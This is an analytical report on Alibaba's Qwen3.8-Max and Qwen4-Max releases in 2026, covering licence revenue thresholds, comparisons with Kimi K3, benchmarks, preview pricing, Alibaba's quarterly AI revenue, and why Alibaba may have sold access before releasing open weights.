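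Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) reports that the licence defines "Model as a Service" broadly enough to include letting third parties run or fine-tune the model, so a company can't avoid the condition by selling customised versions. Forkast found no explicit geographic restrictions.

A start-up that earns $3 million a year from a tool for reviewing contracts can build on the model without paying Alibaba or displaying its name. The tool may well count as a work assistant, but the start-up is far below the threshold. If it grows past $50 million, it will have to negotiate, and by then its product will depend on the model. Switching to another model before then would strengthen its position.

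A messaging app with 150 million monthly users that translates messages with the model would have to credit the model. It wouldn't need a separate licence, however much it earned, because it sells neither access to the model nor an assistant for work. That would change if it added an assistant for writing reports and spreadsheets.

A cloud company with revenue of $500 million needs Alibaba's agreement before it can sell access to the model, but a small host with revenue of $30 million does not.

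The licence is hardest to apply to a company whose main business has nothing to do with AI. Suppose an accounting-software firm earns $60 million a year and launches a Qwen-based assistant that brings in $1 million. According to Forkast, the aggregate revenue of the business counts, so the firm would need a separate licence. The wording in *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* could mean that only revenue from the assistant counts and that the firm wouldn't need one. The firm should ask a lawyer which revenue counts before it launches the assistant.

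### Kimi K3's licence and the plan to share revenue

Moonshot had published a similar licence for K3 two weeks earlier. A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months (Willison, 2026). The small host with $30 million could offer Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B freely but would need Moonshot's permission for K3. The newsletter Interconnected called the K3 threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. The big cloud platforms also exceed Alibaba's higher limit.

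Alibaba's licence is also stricter because it covers work assistants, while the K3 clause that Willison quotes covers only companies that sell access to models. A coding start-up with $60 million in revenue could run K3 inside its product without triggering that clause, but it would need a separate licence for Qwen's model. Alibaba sells two such products itself: Qoder, for coding, and QwenWork, a general AI platform for work.

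Alibaba's licence sets the same attribution thresholds, 100 million users or $20 million in monthly revenue, that Moonshot used for Kimi K2 in July 2025. Mistral went further with Devstral 2 that December and barred any company with more than $20 million in monthly revenue from using the model under its standard licence. By these standards, Alibaba's terms are fairly generous to a large company that wants the model for its own staff.

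The separate licence also lets Alibaba make money from other companies' hosting. Open Source For You's *Alibaba To Introduce Revenue Sharing For Qwen 3.8-Max Open Weights* reported that Alibaba planned to require large cloud providers to share what they earn from offering the model, while exempting researchers, individual developers and small users. The $50 million threshold fits this plan, since it brings large hosts to Alibaba to negotiate. Neither Forkast nor *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* mentions a fixed percentage, so the share may vary between agreements.

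A revenue share would make it harder for hosts to undercut Alibaba, and could be one reason their prices are close to its own. But most of K3's first hosts also charged the same as Moonshot, and no public evidence shows what any of them pay. Hosts may see no reason to charge less than the model's developer.

### The models most developers could run

Qwen released Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August under the Apache 2.0 licence, which sets no revenue thresholds. According to Unsloth, the model needs 17 to 19 gigabytes of memory at 4-bit precision, so it can run on a gaming graphics card such as NVIDIA's RTX 4090 or on a Mac with 24 gigabytes. The large model needs about 80 times as much memory at the same precision.

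Qwen3.8-27B also has two features that Alibaba removed from the large download. It accepts images, and users can turn off its reasoning for any request, as eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reported.

Willison noted that the small model scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, one point below two open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. On the same version of the index, the hosted Qwen3.8-Max scored 58, and Qwen3.7-Max, the paid flagship that Alibaba had kept closed in May, scored 47. Three months after Qwen3.7-Max came out, developers could download a model that scored higher and run it on a good laptop. One index can't show that the small model was better at everything, and a model with so few parameters has less room for facts.

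Willison also found that the model "defaults to wildly overthinking things", but turning reasoning off can make it much less accurate. In October Willison asked it to add pairs of numbers of up to 13 digits and write the answers in words. It got 24% of 5,070 sums right without reasoning and 167 of 169 right with medium reasoning. The second test was smaller, with only one sum for each combination of lengths, but the difference is too large to be luck. Being able to turn reasoning off is still useful, because many everyday requests, such as sorting messages, need no long calculation.

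On Hacker News, one developer complained that Alibaba had released nothing between a model for a home graphics card and one for a data centre. Within two weeks, Qwen filled the gap with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Willison described on 26 August. It has 125 billion parameters, but only 6 billion are active, which makes it fast for its size. It accepts images and is an early preview of the architecture for Qwen4, the next generation.

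Its smallest version takes 75 gigabytes and can run without a graphics card, according to Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*. Willison ran compressed versions on a DGX Spark, NVIDIA's small desktop computer for AI. Heavy compression makes the output less faithful to the original here too, and the 75-gigabyte version's most likely next word matches the original's about 80% of the time. NVIDIA also lists a workstation with four professional graphics cards as suitable hardware, which is expensive but something a small company could own.

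### July's promise and August's release

Alibaba promised in July to open the weights of the finished model "soon", and it did so in less than four weeks. That was better than developers had reason to expect after the lapsed promise of February 2025. The download has the full 2.4 trillion parameters, so Alibaba didn't substitute a smaller language model for the one it had advertised.

The downloadable model handles only text, although in July the Qwen team had presented Qwen3.8-Max as its first multimodal model above a trillion parameters. Alibaba Cloud had not mentioned a reduced version in its Chinese announcement.

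Alibaba also left companies very little time to plan. As noze noted, on 3 August Alibaba was promising the weights for the following week but had not named a day or a licence. A cloud company deciding whether to reserve servers for Qwen3.8 could find out only shortly before it needed the servers that it would also need a separate licence.

Programmers who had tested the preview on code could now move to a copy outside Alibaba's control, if they or their host had the chips to run it. A firm that had tested the preview on scanned contracts could download the small model, which had vision, or the large one, which did not, but it still had to pay Alibaba for a large model with vision.

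## From September to November 2026: hosted updates, Qwen4 Max and Alibaba's revenue

On 2 September 2026, three weeks after releasing the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba improved the hosted model but did not release the new weights. In November it launched the next generation, Qwen4-Max, first as a discounted preview for subscribers and then as a full release. This time it promised open weights only for smaller models. Alibaba's AI revenue grew quickly over the same months, though its results don't show how much the July preview contributed.

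### The September snapshot

Qwen3.8-Max-0902 is a snapshot, a dated version of a hosted model. A snapshot doesn't change after its release. According to TechNode's *Alibaba upgrades Qwen3.8-Max with a new 0902 snapshot* (2026), Alibaba gave the model further post-training for coding and "Cowork-style" tasks, which probably means the kind of office work Anthropic's Cowork agent does. The context window stayed at up to a million tokens.

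Alibaba said the model's front-end coding score on the voting site Arena rose by 22 points to 1,691, putting it in first place. A gain of that size means voters would prefer the new version's work to the old version's about 53% of the time. Claude Opus 5 had led the same ranking in early August with 1,686, so if its score hadn't changed since, the two models were practically level.

Alibaba did not publish the snapshot's weights. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis still listed it as a proprietary model with no weights available.

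The snapshot was expensive to use for long jobs. It scored 34 on the current, harder version of the Intelligence Index, against a median of 44 for comparable models. An average task cost $10.03 and took 43 minutes, compared with a median time of under 12 minutes.

Most of that money went on input. Over the whole index, the snapshot processed 14.6 billion input tokens and generated 151 million output tokens. At Alibaba's prices, the output would have cost about $900 and the input at least $3,500, even if every input token had qualified for the cached rate.

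### The snapshot and the August download

Artificial Analysis also has a page for Qwen's August download, the text-only Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, but it lists no score on the current index to compare with the snapshot's 34. Readers can still use the two pages to compare what each model accepts, costs and delivers.

| | Qwen3.8-Max-0902 | August download |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Not published | Published under Alibaba's own licence |
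| Input | Text and images | Text |
| Context window | 984,000 tokens | 262,000 tokens |
| Price per million tokens from Alibaba | $2 input, $6 output | $2 input, $6 output |
| Wait before the answer begins | 106 seconds | 121 seconds |
| Output speed | 66 tokens per second | 44 tokens per second |

Alibaba charges the same for both, so a developer who uses its API has little reason to choose the open version. The open version's advantages are that other companies can host it and that nobody can withdraw it.

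A secondary report gives benchmark scores for the two models. The snapshot scored 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, and the download scored 82.0%. The gap was much wider on the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the snapshot scored 38.9% and the download 11.1%. The download was slightly ahead on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, 93.5% to 92.8%, a difference of one or two questions out of 198.

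The September training is the obvious explanation, since Alibaba trained the snapshot for coding and it did better on command-line work but not on science. But even before September, the hosted model could hold almost four times as much text as the download, which may run out of room on a long job. The download's score can also depend on which company hosts it, because some hosts run a version compressed to 4 bits.

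The test set-up also makes a large difference to the score. NVIDIA measured 76.0% for the same download on Terminal-Bench 2.1, six points below the figure in the secondary report. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between the download and the snapshot.

To separate the causes, someone would have to test the hosted model of 3 August in the same set-up as the other two. Its lead over the download would show the effect of what Alibaba left out of the public files, and the difference between its score and the snapshot's would show the effect of the new training. Alibaba's published 86.6% for the August model can't be used in this comparison, because it comes from Alibaba's own test set-up.

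The 28-point gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is probably too large to be due to the set-up alone. Developers with difficult command-line work had good reason to try the hosted snapshot first, whatever caused its lead.

### Qwen4-Max: the same first step, without the weights

Alibaba opened a preview of Qwen4-Max on Wednesday 11 November, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026). The model accepts images and video as well as text. Alibaba released the full version on 16 November, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026).

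Token Plan subscribers again got a discount on the preview. Under Alibaba Cloud's Team Edition terms, a request used 20% of the standard Credits, or 8% between 22:00 and 08:00 Beijing time. The daytime rate was double the 10% that subscribers had paid in July.

Alibaba planned to run the November preview until 25 November and wrote that it would make no changes during that period, whereas in July it had warned that it would keep upgrading the model. If the promise covered the model itself, developers who got different results a few days apart could rule out an update as the cause. They still had to test by hand, because the terms continued to ban automated scripts.

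By late November Alibaba had retired the preview. On its page for the Personal Edition, Alibaba Cloud told subscribers that calls to the preview's name now went to the finished model at the standard rate and "may cost more than during the preview". A job that now cost 100 Credits had cost 20 by day and 8 at night at the Team Edition's preview rates. The Personal Edition had a 60% night discount on Qwen3.8-Max, but not on Qwen4-Max.

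| | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Preview began | 19 July | 11 November |
| Token Plan preview rate | 10% of standard | 20% of standard, 8% at night |
| Changes during the preview | Alibaba warned of upgrades | Alibaba promised none |
| Full release | 3 August | 16 November |
| Total and active parameters | 2.4 trillion, 95 billion | 2.4 trillion, 71 billion |
| API price per million input tokens | $2.00 | $1.50 |
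| Open weights | Promised in July, reduced version on 12 August | Promised only for smaller Qwen4 models |

Alibaba presented Qwen4-Max largely as a cheaper way to get work done. A Korean summary of the Qwen team's announcement, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), reports that the model used 24% to 35% fewer tokens than Qwen3.8-Max on Work360, an in-house benchmark of office tasks. The average cost per task fell 62%, from $4.43 to $1.67.

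Much of that saving came from Alibaba cutting the price of ordinary input tokens by 25% and of cached ones by 70%. Using 35% fewer tokens at 25% less per token would cut a bill by about half. The cheaper cached tokens probably account for most of the rest, since agents reread so much text. The 62% therefore depends on Alibaba's November prices as well as on the model.

The model led on four of the 16 benchmarks in the announcement, and Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 led on the other 12. *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by Deccan Chronicle, emphasised the coding results, in which Alibaba reported beating Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

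The biggest difference from the summer was that Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4 Max closed. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasted this with "earlier Qwen flagships", though Qwen3.8-Max is the only Max model that Alibaba has opened. 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reported that Alibaba would release the small and medium Qwen4 models as open source one after another. By early December, Alibaba had announced no plan to open the Max weights.

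Developers who wanted to run a Max model themselves were therefore still using the August version. Alibaba had since released two newer hosted models, the September snapshot and then Qwen4-Max.

### Two quarters of fast growth

Alibaba reported its June-quarter results on 20 August and its September-quarter results on 19 November. The June figures in the table come from Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). Most of the September figures come from a Securities Times report on 凤凰网, *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* (2026). Percentages in brackets show year-on-year growth.

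| | June quarter 2026 | September quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Group revenue | RMB 269.0 billion (+9%) | RMB 271.5 billion (+10%) |
| Cloud and chip business, revenue | RMB 48.4 billion (+45%) | RMB 61.0 billion (+53%) |
| Growth in cloud revenue from outside customers | 45% | 64% |
| AI product revenue | RMB 12.4 billion (at least doubled) | RMB 17.9 billion (at least doubled) |
| AI labs and apps, revenue | RMB 3.3 billion (+16%) | RMB 4.4 billion (+51%) |

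AI products grew fastest. Their revenue rose by 45% in one quarter, and their size relative to the whole cloud and chip business rose from about 26% to 29%. Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* adds that recurring revenue from outside customers, which excludes sales of computing equipment, grew by 67%, so one-off hardware deals don't explain the acceleration.

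Alibaba now reports its model labs together with the Qwen app and the office agent QwenWork. In the June quarter, this group had an adjusted EBITA loss of RMB 13.9 billion (about $2 billion), compared with RMB 3.2 billion a year earlier. Adjusted EBITA is a measure of operating profit that leaves out amortisation and some other items.

The cloud and chip business made RMB 5.6 billion on the same measure, RMB 3.2 billion more than a year before. Even if Qwen had brought in all of that increase, it would have covered less than a third of the extra losses in the labs and apps. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model team, because those losses include the cost of the consumer app.

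The June announcement mentioned Qwen3.8-Max among more recent events and noted that Alibaba had "opened its model weights with 2.4 trillion parameters". It didn't mention the missing vision component. A shorter summary that Alibaba (2026) published the same day discussed Qwen's open-source strategy but not Token Plan.

Selling access to models has become a sizeable business for Alibaba. According to the summary in StatementDog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, managers said on the August earnings call that this revenue was running at more than RMB 16 billion a year, and they kept their target of RMB 30 billion a year by the end of December. The August rate is about RMB 4 billion a quarter, more than a fifth of AI product revenue in the September quarter. In April, the Financial Times had found that access to models earned Alibaba little revenue.

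The managers said that Alibaba's own models still accounted for most of that money, but that other companies' models brought in a substantial share at similar margins. In November, Token Plan included models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, and the Team Edition also had older Kimi models from Moonshot.

Alibaba said on the November call that its AI revenue would top $10 billion a year, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). The September quarter's $2.67 billion was already slightly above that pace.

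None of these figures isolates the effect of the July preview. The June quarter ended 19 days before the preview began. The September quarter includes the preview, but also the full release, the open weights, the September snapshot and everything else Alibaba's cloud business sold.

The preview's direct effect on sales would be hard to see anyway. A million new subscribers paying for a full quarter of the cheapest personal plan, which cost 39 yuan a month in November, would have added 117 million yuan, or about 0.7% of AI product revenue. Any larger effect would have to come from companies that tried the preview and later spent much more on the API or on rented computers, and Alibaba hasn't published figures on them.

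### Three billion downloads

Qwen's downloads also grew, though accounts differ on how fast. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported more than three billion downloads "in the past six months". Five days later, Alibaba gave the same figure as the total "to date".

Alibaba's version is more plausible. The company had claimed over a billion downloads early in the year, so a total of three billion in August would mean up to two billion more in between. Alibaba also counted more than 300,000 models that others had built from Qwen, up from 200,000.

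Rai compared the three billion with 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta. Those two figures come from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and cover only 2026, while the three billion is an all-time total, so they aren't comparable. Qwen could still be far ahead, and Hugging Face described it as part of the "default workflow" for developers choosing a model to adapt.

These numbers are almost useless for judging Qwen3.8-Max, because Rai's article appeared on 15 August, three days after Alibaba published the weights, and very few people own computers that can run them. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since one company may download a model many times while another may download it once and serve thousands of customers.

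Download counts also don't show whether developers go on to rent Alibaba's computers, as its chairman, Joe Tsai, had argued they would. In its August results, Alibaba cited the research firm Omdia, which ranked Alibaba Cloud first in China's AI cloud market in 2025, with a share of 38.1%. Another firm, IDC, had put its share at 27% for the first half of that year, far behind ByteDance. The two firms may define the market differently, and neither figure shows which customers came because of Qwen.

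### Why Alibaba sold access first

The best-supported explanation for the paid preview is that Alibaba used early access to sell subscriptions. Competition with Kimi K3 probably explains the announcement date and the promise of open weights better than it explains the preview. Alibaba may also have benefited from user feedback and cheap night-time computing.

In July, Alibaba Cloud launched Token Plan's Personal Edition on the same day as the Qwen3.8-Max preview and used the model to advertise it. It did something similar on 9 November, two days before the Qwen4-Max preview, when it raised the monthly allowance on all four personal plans and cut the price of the most expensive one. New customers could get the two cheapest plans at half price until the end of the month. Alibaba had an obvious reason to want more subscribers, because it aimed to nearly double its revenue from model access between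 August and December.

Alibaba has been fairly open about the commercial purpose of its free models. In its August summary, the company says that Qwen's open-source strategy is "turning ecosystem adoption into cloud monetization opportunities". The Next Web's *Alibaba unveils Qwen3.8-Max, its most capable model, closing on Moonshot in size* gives the same reason for open weights.

That argument explains why Alibaba would release the weights, but not why it would wait. The delay made Alibaba the only seller of Qwen3.8-Max for 24 days, nine of them at full API prices. After 12 August, other hosts could offer the downloaded model, though large ones needed a separate licence that may include a share of their revenue. Alibaba couldn't have earned much from the preview at a tenth of the normal rate, so the plan made sense only if enough people kept paying after 3 August. Alibaba would have to publish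 that number to show whether the plan worked.

Alibaba made its announcement two or three days after Kimi K3 came out and gave no benchmarks, licence or release date, which suggests that it was in a hurry. Moonshot had also promised to publish K3's weights, which would have made another closed Max model look worse.

But Alibaba had already sold previews first with Qwen3-Max in 2025 and Qwen3.6-Max in April 2026, both before K3, and it did so again with Qwen4-Max. It also had a working version of Qwen3.8-Max before the K3 launch, since the model's 16-day programming demonstration must have begun around 14 July.

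In November, Alibaba again faced a strong Kimi model and didn't promise to open its own flagship, so pressure from Moonshot wasn't always enough to make it release the weights of its largest model. Alibaba hasn't named K3 as a reason for the Qwen3.8-Max preview or the promise of open weights. No internal evidence is available to show when Alibaba chose 19 July or whether it had decided to open the weights before Moonshot's launch.

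Alibaba may have offered an unfinished model to get feedback. It described Qwen3.8-Max as "continuously evolving" in July, and 15 days of real use would have helped it find failures that its own tests had missed. By November, Alibaba's terms let it use personal subscribers' requests and the model's answers for optimisation. Those subscribers' coding and office sessions would also suit the training behind the September snapshot, though Alibaba hasn't said what data it used.

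The Qwen4-Max preview fits this explanation less well. If Alibaba kept its promise to change nothing, users were testing a fixed model. The finished version arrived after only five days, which is enough time to find and fix faults in the service but very little time to collect data, retrain a model of this size and test it again. Alibaba also excluded Team subscribers' conversations from training. It hasn't published a list of what changed between either preview and its finished model, which would help to settle how much feedback mattered.

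Alibaba's own statements most clearly support the explanation that it wanted to use idle computers at night, because Qoder gave that as the reason for July's night rate. In November the Personal Edition still offered night discounts, with 60% off Qwen3.8-Max and 50% off several DeepSeek models, so discounting at night was no longer tied to a preview.

Alibaba had a strong incentive to keep its machines busy, because a chip costs nearly as much to own when it is idle as when it is in use. The company spent RMB 67.7 billion on capital investment in the June quarter, 75% more than a year earlier. In the September quarter its free cash flow was negative RMB 34.5 billion, mainly because of spending on cloud infrastructure, according to 东方财富网's *阿里最新财报* (2026).

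But idle machines can't explain the 90% discount by day. In August, managers attributed part of the cloud's growth to a shortage of computing power, so Alibaba could probably have sold some of those daytime hours to other customers for more. Giving them up makes more sense as a cost of attracting subscribers. Alibaba is trying to ease the shortage partly with its own chips, which it is using to train the next Qwen model (TechNode, *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model*, 2026). It hasn't published how busy its servers are at different hours, so outsiders can't tell how much the night-time requests cost it.
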